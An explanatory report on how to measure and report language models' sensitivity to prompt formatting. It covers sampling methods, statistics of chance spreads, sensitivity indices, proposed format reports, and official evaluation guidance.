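A template shows how a model's input is formatted, but not which formats were most common in its training data. *K2-Horizon* is an exception among recent models because the K2 Team released its pre-training data and the programs needed to regenerate the later training data. Anyone with enough computing power could count how often JSON or XML appears. Outsiders have to guess these frequencies for closed models.

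Developers also can't see the markup that OpenAI uses to describe tools to a model. A developer who uses the dedicated field for tools sends a structured description, which OpenAI turns into text for the model, and sees only the resulting tool call. OpenAI's 2% figure suggests that this markup suits GPT-4.1 slightly better than a description written into the prompt, but developers can't copy it or test variations of it.

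Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, including past versions (Willison, 2026), but not those for Claude Code, its coding agent, or Claude Cowork. People who use the website or mobile apps can therefore check whether a change in formatting coincided with a new system prompt. If it didn't, the cause could be the model, the template or the software that displays the answer.

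Token probabilities would help users detect a preference without knowing its cause, because they show how close a model came to giving a different answer. But OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-6.2 to remove the setting that returns these probabilities, since the new models don't support it. Those developers have to compare written answers instead, and need many more requests to detect a small difference.

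## How can the format sensitivity of one model be measured?

A tester can measure a model's format sensitivity by running it on the same questions in several formats with the same meaning, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and summarizing how much the scores vary. The choice of formats and chance can both make a model look more sensitive than it is.

### Choosing formats with the same meaning

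Sclar and colleagues wrote a program called FormatSpread, which generates formats from explicit rules and then estimates the spread. The rules form a *grammar* that describes how to build a prompt from parts. A field such as "Passage: [text]" consists of a label, a separator and a place for the text. The grammar can vary the label's capitalization, the separator, the characters between fields, and the numbering of any options. For example, it can turn

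```
Passage: [text]
Answer: [text]
```

into

```
PASSAGE - [text], ANSWER - [text]
```

Sclar and colleagues count two formats as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same labels, ignoring capitals. FormatSpread therefore never replaces "Passage" with a synonym. Separators that match in the original format have to change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too. The solved examples keep their content and order even though their formatting changes.

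These rules can produce formats that look unnatural. For instance, the grammar may put a semicolon right after a passage that ends with a full stop. In a manual check, Sclar and colleagues found unusual combinations of this kind in less than 20% of cases. Most users have little interest in the worst score in a set if it comes from a format that nobody would choose.

A single faulty prompt can also dominate the results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested three models on MMLU exam questions with several versions of the prompt. Four versions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the choice among them accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were too long and got cut off. Counting those responses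 as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the uncertainty to 70%. Messing excluded this version because it changed the required answer, not just the way of asking for it. Testers who include different answer formats should report parseability separately, as *Format Sensitivity Index* does.

### Finding the best and worst formats

The grammar can produce far more formats than anyone could test. FormatSpread draws a random sample of, say, 320 and looks for the best and worst in the sample while running few evaluations on the rest. It uses *Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing among options whose quality is uncertain.

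FormatSpread represents what it has learned about each format's accuracy with a Beta distribution. This distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). At the start, *b* is 5 for every format, and *a* is normally set so that the mean equals the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 60%, every format starts with *a* = 7.5 and *b* = 5. FormatSpread then repeats these steps:

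1. Draw one random number from each format's distribution.
2. Pick the format with the highest number.
3. Test that format on a small batch of new questions.
4. Add the number of right answers to its *a* and the number of wrong answers to its *b*.

If the chosen format gets 14 of 20 questions right, its parameters become 21.5 and 11, its mean rises to 66%, and its distribution narrows. A format that has done badly in many tests will rarely produce the highest number again, but one with few tests still has a fair chance because its distribution is wide. Halfway through the budget, FormatSpread starts picking the lowest number instead, to find the worst format. This second search starts from all the earlier results.

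Sclar and colleagues compared three ways of dividing 51,200 evaluations among 320 sampled formats, an average of 160 per format. Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread across those formats. Testing all formats equally came within 4 points, and UCB, which adds a bonus to the scores of formats with few tests, came within 11.

For GPT-3.5, the search took 40,000 evaluations per task and cost less than $10, or less than 0.025 cents per answer. That price is realistic only for short prompts and answers. If a model reasons at length and each answer costs one cent, the same search costs $400.

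### How much of a spread is chance?

Scores differ even when format has no effect, because each one comes from a limited number of questions. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five formats, and that a tester uses 200 different questions for each format. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

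Some of the five scores will be too high and others too low. On average, the highest and lowest of five such scores are about 2.33 standard errors apart, so the tester should expect a spread of 7.5 points although the true spread is zero. The expected spread grows with more formats and shrinks with more questions:

| Formats | Questions per format | Standard error | Expected spread from chance alone |
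|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 200 | 3.2 points | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 200 | 3.2 points | 12.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

These figures use a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on this approximation are inadequate for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Even the 200-question figures are therefore rough.

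Using the same questions for every format removes much of this noise. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all five scores rise together and the gaps between them stay the same. Only the questions that the model gets right in one format and wrong in another affect the comparison. Suppose that this happens on 12% of the questions for any two formats, with as many changes in one direction as in the other. The expected spread is then

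2.33 × √(0.12 / (2 × 200)) = 0.040, or 4.0 points,

instead of 7.5.

A paired test uses the same idea to compare two formats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to two formats on one model. McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used to compare models, also works here. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both formats, getting 14 right only with format A and 6 right only with format B. The gap is 4 percentage points. If the formats were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better.

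The test is misleading if the tester first looks at all the scores and then compares the best format with the worst. Ten formats make 45 pairs, and about two of them would look significant at the usual 5% level even if all ten were equally good. The winner's score is also too high on average. Messing gives a formula for this effect:

expected inflation = expected maximum of K standard normal draws × standard deviation of the noise.

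For ten formats, the first term is about 1.54, so a standard error of 3.2 points would make the best score about 5 points too high. One remedy is to pick the best and worst formats on half of the questions and measure the gap between them on the other half.

### Why spreads over different numbers of formats don't compare

Testing more formats increases the spread from real differences between formats as well as the spread from chance. In Sclar and colleagues' tests of 500 formats on Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 4 points for the median task. If the scores on such a task followed a normal distribution, the expected spread would be about 12 points for ten formats and about 24 for all 500, even though the model's sensitivity is the same in both cases.

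A spread of 5 points over four formats may indicate more sensitivity than a spread of 8 points over twenty. To compare the two, a tester can repeatedly draw four of the twenty formats at random and average the resulting spreads. This corrects for the number of formats but not for their kind, so a spread over four document formats, such as Markdown and JSON, still isn't comparable to a spread over four ways of placing a colon.

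### Running the same prompt again

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists random sampling and small differences in how hardware performs calculations among the causes. Messing cites an earlier finding that even when the model always chose the most probable token, accuracy could vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine points. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up 10–34% of the variance in the outputs.

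If a tester runs each format once, these differences look like effects of format. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once in *Brittlebench*, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the two sources of variation separately. It asks each survey question ten times with one prompt, then once with each of 30 differently worded prompts, and calculates a standard deviation for each set. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two of the ten responses are valid, the paper treats the first standard deviation as undefined rather than zero, since a zero would make the model look perfectly stable.

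Miller also offers a rule for how many runs are enough. As *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains, the tester runs 100 random questions ten times each and calculates two variances. Further runs bring little benefit once

average variance within a question / number of runs

is much smaller than the variance between the questions' average scores.

This rule is meant for estimating a model's accuracy, and following it can produce too few runs for comparing formats. In the example with shared questions, suppose the changes on 12% of the questions are all due to random sampling. The variance within questions is then 0.06 on average, and the variance between them is 0.15. Four runs reduce the variance within questions to 0.015, a tenth of the variance between them, so by this rule, four runs or fewer are enough. Those runs lower the standard error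 of the accuracy only from 3.2 to 2.9 points. But they halve the expected chance spread between formats, from 4.0 to 2.0 points, because the differences between questions cancel out and random sampling is the only noise left. More runs would reduce the spread further.

If the format itself causes the changes, repeating the runs won't remove them. The tester then needs more questions to learn whether the gains and losses balance out.

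### Questions, formats or repeats?

Messing's framework can help divide a limited budget. For one model at fixed settings, a simplified version is

variance of the average score = Q/N + F/V + I/(N × V) + R/(N × V × K),

where N is the number of questions, V the number of formats and K the number of runs for each combination. Q measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and F how much formats differ in average accuracy. I covers cases where a format helps on some questions and hurts on others, and R is the noise between runs.

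Adding questions shrinks every term except F/V. A tester who uses only one format can therefore get a very precise score that is far from the model's average over formats. Messing observed this when language models judged chatbot answers. For 2,000 comparisons made with one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, less often than for 100 comparisons.

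On MMLU, differences between questions caused about 80% of the uncertainty, so the best plan was to add questions first and prompts once the questions ran out. Asking every question three times with a single prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of calls. These results apply to estimating an average score, and measuring F itself requires several formats from the start. A tester can estimate all four quantities in a small pilot study before committing to a larger one.

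In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) also treat prompts as a random sample and estimate how many a tester must draw for a meaningful result. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across formats, the average over 16 random formats has a standard error of 1 point from the choice of formats alone. Halving that error takes 64 formats.

### Which number should summarize the results?

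The spread is easy to understand, but it uses only the highest and lowest scores. Suppose one model scores 80% in nine formats and 60% in a tenth, while another scores 80% in five formats and 60% in the other five. Both have a spread of 20 points, but a user who picks a format at random is five times as likely to get a bad one with the second model.

The mean and standard deviation use all the scores, and neither grows systematically with the number of formats. It is also easy to correct the standard deviation for noise, because variances add:

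true variance across formats ≈ observed variance − noise variance.

With an observed standard deviation of 4.0 points and noise of 1.7 points, as in the example with shared questions, the corrected standard deviation is about 3.6 points. But one very bad format among many good ones can be hard to detect from the standard deviation, so it helps to report the range too. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports the mean, standard deviation and range for eight nearly identical prompts.

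For a system that has to work with whatever format its users choose, the worst score may matter most. Testers can also report the largest drop from a default format, but this leaves out any format that scores higher than the default. In Romanou and colleagues' padding tests, Claude Opus 4.5's largest drop averaged 1.9 points, while the gap between its best and worst results averaged 3.3 points, so some padding must have raised its score.

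Quantiles are a compromise between the average and the extremes. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, interpret the 5% quantile as the performance that a user with no experience in writing prompts might get, the median as typical, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. Their method, PromptEval, estimates the whole distribution of scores without testing every question with every prompt. In its simplest form, it assumes that

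probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ depends only on the prompt and β only on the difficulty of the question. PromptEval tests a small, balanced selection of combinations, estimates θ and β from the results, and uses them to predict the missing ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues could usually estimate the median accurately from 200 evaluations. On MMLU, they accurately estimated a range of quantiles across 100 prompts with about as many evaluations as two ordinary runs of the benchmark. Extreme quantiles were harder to estimate, so PromptEval is better for measuring typical performance than for measuring the spread. The formula also assumes that a better prompt helps on every question, which isn't always true.

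They also tested 15 open models on every MMLU question with 100 prompts. Most models had an average spread of around 10 points within a subject, but much smaller spreads when the scores were averaged over all 57 subjects. Noise could explain much of this difference. If prompts of equal accuracy gave different results on 12% of the questions, as in the earlier example, chance alone would spread the scores of 100 prompts by about 8 points on a subject of average size (about 245 questions) and by 1 point on the full benchmark. Real preferences that differ between subjects would also cancel out in the average.

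### Changes that accuracy misses

Accuracy counts a model that always gives the same wrong answer the same as one that gives a different wrong answer in each format. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index that can tell them apart. It takes the answer that a model wrote for one prompt and checks how probable the same answer is with another prompt:

POSIX = average of |log P(answer | other prompt) − log P(answer | its own prompt)| / tokens in the answer.

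The average covers all ordered pairs of prompts for each question, and then all questions. If a model gives the one-token answer "B" a probability of 80% in one format and 20% in another, that pair contributes log 4, or 1.39.

For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, POSIX was 1.11 when the prompt template changed, 0.11 for paraphrases and 0.09 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect, at 0.25, compared with 0.15 for templates. Instruction tuning lowered POSIX for template changes on MMLU from 1.12 to 0.81 for Llama-2-7B but raised it from 1.22 to 1.46 for Mistral-7B.

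POSIX can detect a change in confidence before it alters an answer, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. It is also misleading when formats require the answer to be written differently. If one prompt labels its options with letters and another with numbers, "B" is improbable with the second prompt even if the model would choose the same option. POSIX requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

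*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) instead measures how a format changes the way words in the question jointly affect the model's output. It takes five prompts that differ only in capitals, separators and option markers, and compares every pair.

Romanou and colleagues look at whether individual answers change between right and wrong. They split the variance of these results into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to differences between prompts for the same question. Their *brittleness score* is the second part divided by the total. It was about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

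A model can have a high brittleness score and a small spread. If its accuracy is 70% in every format, but 12% of its answers switch between right and wrong from any one format to another, the second part of the variance is 0.06 and the total is 0.21. Its brittleness score is then 29%, although its true spread is zero. This also helps explain why prompts accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU in *Brittlebench* but only 2.7% in Messing's study. Messing measured effects on the average score, where gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancel out. *Brittlebench* also made harsher changes, such as typos, and tested different models.

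### Testing thousands of prompts per question

Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE*, collected 250 million answers to see what smaller tests miss. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied five things: the option labels (6 choices), the separator between options (7), the order of the options (6), the wording of the instruction (13), and whether the prompt had five solved examples or none. That makes 6,552 prompts per question. They tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service.

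OLMo, one of the five models, scored from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, depending on the prompt. This range can't be attributed to punctuation alone, because some of the prompts always put the correct option first. A model that nearly always picks the first option would score close to 100% on those prompts, and close to 0% if the correct option were always somewhere else. A test of format sensitivity should keep the order of the options fixed or average over several orders.

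To study one feature at a time, Habba and colleagues averaged over all the others. Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but only the third best for Mistral-7B. Mistral's accuracy also varied by 8% between wordings of the instruction. In 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects, its score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts, so a test with only that prompt would have overestimated its typical performance.

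Habba and colleagues also used the data to compare ways of choosing a good prompt from a limited number of results. Picking the prompt with the highest observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of results. With less data, it worked better to choose each feature separately, such as the option labels or the separator. A single prompt can score well by luck on a few questions, whereas the average for a separator draws on every prompt that contains it. This is consistent with Sclar and colleagues' finding that single features rarely predict accuracy well, since even a weak preference can be a better guide than a lucky score.

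The model answered some questions correctly with every prompt and others with none. A test made up mostly of such questions will show a small spread, even if the model is very sensitive to format on questions of medium difficulty.

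## What should a format report for a model contain, and is it worth the cost?

A *format report* is a published record of how one model version's results vary across stated formats. Developers could use it to choose a format for an application, and readers of a benchmark score could use it to judge how far to trust the score.

The guidance that Hamilton and Mimno want for each new model would mainly help people choose a format, while the range of scores that Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting would mainly help readers judge a score.

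A report written for one purpose may not serve the other. A developer who knows only that a model scores between 60% and 80% depending on the format still has to find out which format gives 80%. If the report only recommends Markdown, a reader can't tell whether a score measured with JSON is 2 or 20 points too low.

Publishing the score for each format would help both groups, but each needs a different set of formats. A developer is probably choosing among a few, such as Markdown, XML and JSON. A range meant for judging scores should come from a random sample of formats that people might plausibly use, because a hand-picked set could leave out those that score badly.

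### What to write down

*Format Sensitivity Index* recommends reporting the type of wrapper, the number of prompt tokens, parseability, and a measure of sensitivity with a confidence interval. As a simpler alternative, it suggests giving the lowest and highest scores alongside the mean.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, asks for more detail about the procedure, including at least the exact template, the decoding settings (such as temperature), the policy for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining results. If two models swap places under reasonable changes to the procedure, it recommends calling the ranking "protocol-sensitive" instead of publishing a single order.

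The rule for combining repeated runs can matter more than its average effect suggests. *Format Sensitivity Index* averaged over five runs of each question. Taking the majority answer instead would have lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but it would have changed the result by 12.1 points for one combination of model, task and wrapper.

Ulurmak and Kurban also distinguish repeating a test from checking its robustness. Rerunning the same template shows whether a result is repeatable, while changing the template shows whether the result depends on it. Publishing the exact template therefore makes a score easier to reproduce but does not show how much the score depends on the format.

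A report should also state whether every model got the same formats or each got its own best one. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international AI measurement and evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to score all models in the same way, but to choose whether to use the same prompts based on the purpose of the test. A test of what a model can do at its best may need a prompt adapted to it, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about the model's abilities.

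### A sample report for Phi-4

Here is a one-page report for Phi-4, filled in with results from *Format Sensitivity Index*. A blank cell means the paper's text and tables don't give the information.

| Item | Phi-4 |
|---|---|
| Access | Through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies |
| Exact version and host | |
| Date of the test | |
| Chat template | |
| Prompt templates | Excerpts, plus a summary of each format's output rules |
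| Formats | Bare answer; JSON object; labeled lines; labeled lines between markers; reasoning followed by an answer line |
| Tasks | BoolQ, PIQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, with 200 questions each |
| Runs | Five per question and format |
| Output limit | 24 tokens |
| Temperature | |
| Prompt tokens for each format | |
| Combining rule | Average over all runs, with unreadable answers counted as wrong |
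| Mean accuracy across formats | |
| Best format and its accuracy | |
| Lowest accuracy given | 0.7%, with JSON |
| Mean spread in accuracy | 76.3 points (95% confidence interval: 60.7 to 87.2) |
| Parseability with JSON | 2.8% |
| Mean spread in parseability | 96.9 points (95% confidence interval: 94.8 to 98.8) |

Even with these gaps, the report would be useful to someone who wants JSON from Phi-4. They would learn that asking for JSON may not be enough, and that they should try enforcing the format or removing code fences before reading the answer. Including the output limit is just as important, because the limit may have cut some answers short.

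The report is less useful to someone looking for the best format. The paper mentions a model that scored above 75% with labeled lines between markers, but doesn't name the model. Across all four models, this format was the best in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and task, which is too few to assume that it was the best for Phi-4.

The paper divides the spread on each task by the mean accuracy on that task, and for Phi-4 this ratio averages 2.37. Dividing Phi-4's average spread by that ratio suggests a mean accuracy of roughly 0.763 / 2.37 = 0.32, or 32%. This is a rough estimate because dividing the averages generally gives a different result from averaging the per-task ratios. A mean of 32% could come from two formats that work well and three that fail, or from one good format and several mediocre ones. A full report should give the score for each format so that users can tell which.

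The report should also briefly explain that its confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the seven tasks, so they show how much the average spread might change with a different set of similar tasks. They don't cover formats that the study left out or later changes to how a company hosts the model.

Prompt length is on the list because one format may do better only because it is longer or shorter. To reduce this problem, the study padded prompts with whitespace so that all those for a task had the same number of characters. When it then kept only the cases in which the token counts were within 5% of each other, the mean spread across the four models hardly changed, from 39.1 to 39.4 points, so length is unlikely to explain the result. A report should mention any padding, because extra whitespace also changes the format.

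### Who could publish it, and where?

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that accompany a model. According to *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026), the suggested sections of a model card include factors, metrics, quantitative analyses, and caveats and recommendations. A format report would fit into these sections without a new kind of document. Format would be one of the factors, and a table of scores for each format would go under quantitative analyses. System cards, the longer reports that companies publish with major models, could include the same table.

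*What You Prompt is What You Get* proposes separate *prompt cards*, which describe the prompt used in a particular application. They add sections on context, prompt architecture and data security but leave out the sections on metrics and evaluation data, so they are better suited to documenting one prompt than to comparing several.

The developer of a model is best placed to write a format report, because it knows the exact version and chat template and can run the tests before release. But developers currently report their test settings poorly. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with basic settings, such as the temperature, the output limit and the prompt template. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both the developer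 and an outside party had reported a result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the settings fields and developers 0.0%.

Some of the missing settings may exist elsewhere. For example, OpenAI published the full prompt behind GPT-4.1's SWE-bench score in a prompting guide, and someone copying the score from a leaderboard into a database could easily miss it. This is a good reason to keep settings and scores together.

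A shared database could hold format reports. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes one with results for more than 22,000 models. Each entry records whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and an optional file can hold the individual prompts and answers. The database accepts incomplete entries and keeps conflicting ones. LLaMA 65B, for instance, has reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because two testers used different evaluation software.

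Several entries that differ only in format would together form a format report. Anyone could add a missing format later, and readers could recalculate the mean or the worst case for the formats they care about. The main obstacle is that contributors often leave out the settings. On average across the 31 sources and formats in the database, only 23% of entries give the temperature.

Independent testers would have less reason to favor a particular model, but they currently cover very little. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

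A new testing program at NIST, the US standards agency, could help. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST will test models on data that developers can't see, using common metrics and scoring. It is starting with models that handle images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and plans to add language processing later. NIST could naturally extend the program by running part of each test in several formats.

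### What official guidance says about prompts

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code requires signatories to evaluate models with at least state-of-the-art *elicitation*, meaning methods that bring out a model's full abilities, such as prompt engineering. The evaluations must also be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes.

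These rules give developers a reason to find a format that works well, but a developer could satisfy the elicitation requirement with just one. The rules are also in the code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The code's transparency chapter covers all providers of general-purpose models and may be a better place for advice to users. Its first commitment, as listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to keep documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that build the model into their own systems. The commitment doesn't mention formats, but those companies have to choose them, so a format report would suit its purpose.

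In January 2026, the US agency NIST published a first draft of its guidance on benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The NAAIMES document, which followed in July, builds on this draft and gives more specific advice on prompts. Evaluators may adjust the formatting "to match model expectations", but should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also save the prompt templates, the model version and the name of the hosting company.

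An evaluator who follows this advice will already have much of the material for a format report. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep records of the settings they tried and discarded, though it doesn't ask them to publish scores across formats. Publishing the scores from those trials would add little work, but the scores would be a biased sample if the evaluator stopped testing as soon as a format worked.

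### Is the cost reasonable?

The cost of a full test grows in proportion to the number of formats. Suppose a tester uses 500 questions, asks each one four times and pays one cent per answer. Testing one format then costs $20, and testing ten costs $200. For an agent that costs a dollar per attempt, the same tests cost $2,000 and $20,000.

A full test of 320 formats on 2,500 questions takes 800,000 answers, but Sclar and colleagues' search method estimated the spread to within two points using only 5% of them.

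Publishing the results can also save money overall. If a hundred teams each ran the $200 test, they would spend $20,000 to learn much the same thing. Batzner and colleagues argue similarly for sharing results in general, and estimate that repeating the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Format reports would save less than this comparison suggests, because preferences depend on the task and many teams would still have to test on their own tasks.

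NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. For format reports, they could sensibly start by publishing the exact template, which costs almost nothing, and then test a handful of common formats. Searching through hundreds of formats makes sense mainly when a small difference between models matters or a bad format could do serious harm.

### Do the results expire too quickly?

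A new model version can make a report outdated within months. Results can also change for the same version, because a host may serve it with a faulty chat template or at reduced numerical precision, as NAAIMES warns. NAAIMES recommends running a few questions and comparing the scores with published ones before starting a full test.

A dated format report would make this check more informative. Suppose a report lists scores of 93% with JSON and 92% with plain text, and a user now gets 60% and 92%. The user has good reason to suspect a problem specific to JSON, such as a change in the template or in the software that reads the answers. A single published score for plain text would not reveal this.

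For a new version, a tester could start by retesting the best and worst formats from the old report. If the gap between them is about the same, the old ranking may still be a useful guide. If the gap has disappeared or reversed, a new full test is worthwhile. This check can miss another format that has become much worse, so the report should list the retested formats. Reports on open-weight models stay useful longer because anyone can keep using the same weights.

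### Would developers choose flattering formats?

Sclar and colleagues cite a 2023 post by the researcher Armen Aghajanyan about an internal model that gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU when the option labels changed from "A" to "(A)". A company that tried both formats and published only the better score would gain an advantage over competitors that used the default, so companies would have an incentive to do this.

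*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines this problem for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It compares the usual leaderboard with versions in which one model gets its best prompt and the others get the default or their worst. The standard deviation across prompts was typically 2–6% of a model's mean score on a task, but it reached 30–45% for the BGE models on some tasks. The prompts contained different instructions, so these results are evidence about prompt choice in general rather than format alone.

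*Format Sensitivity Index* acknowledges that people could use its measures to search for wrappers that inflate scores. It recommends testing several wrappers and publishing the templates so that others can check the results. Announcing the formats before the test would also help, because a developer could not then quietly drop the ones that scored badly.

Using a model's best format can be fair if every model gets the same opportunity and the final score comes from questions that weren't used to choose the format. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions to choose settings and 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.0 points on the full set but 4.6 points on a fifth of it. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester choosing among only three formats could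 reserve far more questions for the final score.

### Could better models or tools make reports unnecessary?

If stronger models stop being sensitive to format, detailed reports will be less useful. Several strong models already have small spreads on short tasks, but they don't all behave alike. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked commercial models to read the direction of symbols on eye charts, using two versions of the prompt. The table shows how often a model's most common answer for a chart stayed the same:

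| Model | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 100% |
| GPT | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini | 75% | 50% |
| Grok | 42% | 100% |

Thinking removed the difference for Grok but made Gemini less consistent. These figures are only suggestive, because the two prompts may differ in more than format and a model can be consistently wrong. All the percentages could also have come from a set of 12 charts, in which case each chart would account for about eight percentage points. Still, a user who assumed that all of these models ignored small prompt changes would have been wrong about two of them in fast mode.

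A report of a small spread would also be useful, because developers could then choose a format for its cost or convenience. It would take little work to produce, since a few formats and questions can be enough to rule out a very large effect on common tasks.

Training or tools might fix the problem instead. Sclar and colleagues leave it to future research to find training methods that make models robust to format. Fine-tuning on varied formats has had mixed results so far, and neither constrained decoding nor formatting the answer in a second call helps in every case. Users can find out whether a fix works for a particular model only by comparing formats before and after applying it, and a format report would contain those results.

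### Why not use one standard format?

A common standard would solve part of the problem for much less money. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that specifies the prompt format, the solved examples, how to calculate probabilities and the form of the task. Two teams that follow it should get similar scores for the same model, which they can't expect if each makes its own choices.

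But OLMES allows different formats for different models. Gu and colleagues want to compare small base models, which need cloze scoring, with larger ones that can choose an option's letter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which uses OLMES to evaluate the OLMo 2 models, therefore scores each model with both methods and keeps the better result. This treats models equally, though their final scores may come from different formats.

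A standard format also can't show whether a ranking would hold in other formats. Everyone who used it would agree on the winner, but users with a different format could get better results from the other model, as the reversals in Sclar and colleagues' tests show. Reporting the main score in a standard format and the range across a few alternatives would combine the advantages of both approaches.

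### Who needs more than one format?

Many people who build systems on a model need only one format that works well enough, as Sclar and colleagues concede. A format report might give them a better starting point, but a test on their own data would still be more informative.

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores across formats when researchers compare their own system with a standard model. Suppose a team spends weeks improving the prompt for its new system, then tests the standard model in the first format that comes to mind. Some of the new system's apparent advantage could come from the standard model's poor format. Testing the standard model in several formats would show how much of the advantage is due to format.

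A range is also useful when the builder doesn't control the format, such as when customers write their own prompts, or when mistakes could harm people. For a model that classifies stereotypes, for example, Sclar and colleagues think it is important to report the accuracy ordinary users might encounter. NAAIMES likewise suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk and averages to describe typical performance.

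Safety tests might need a range for the same reason, but the case is weaker so far. Most evidence on format comes from tests of ability, and Ulurmak and Kurban consider an effect on safety scores a concern that still needs testing. They recommend that safety studies publish their templates and try reasonable changes of format before treating a score as independent of the procedure. A developer could first repeat a small part of an existing safety test in a few formats, and extend the test only if the results differ.
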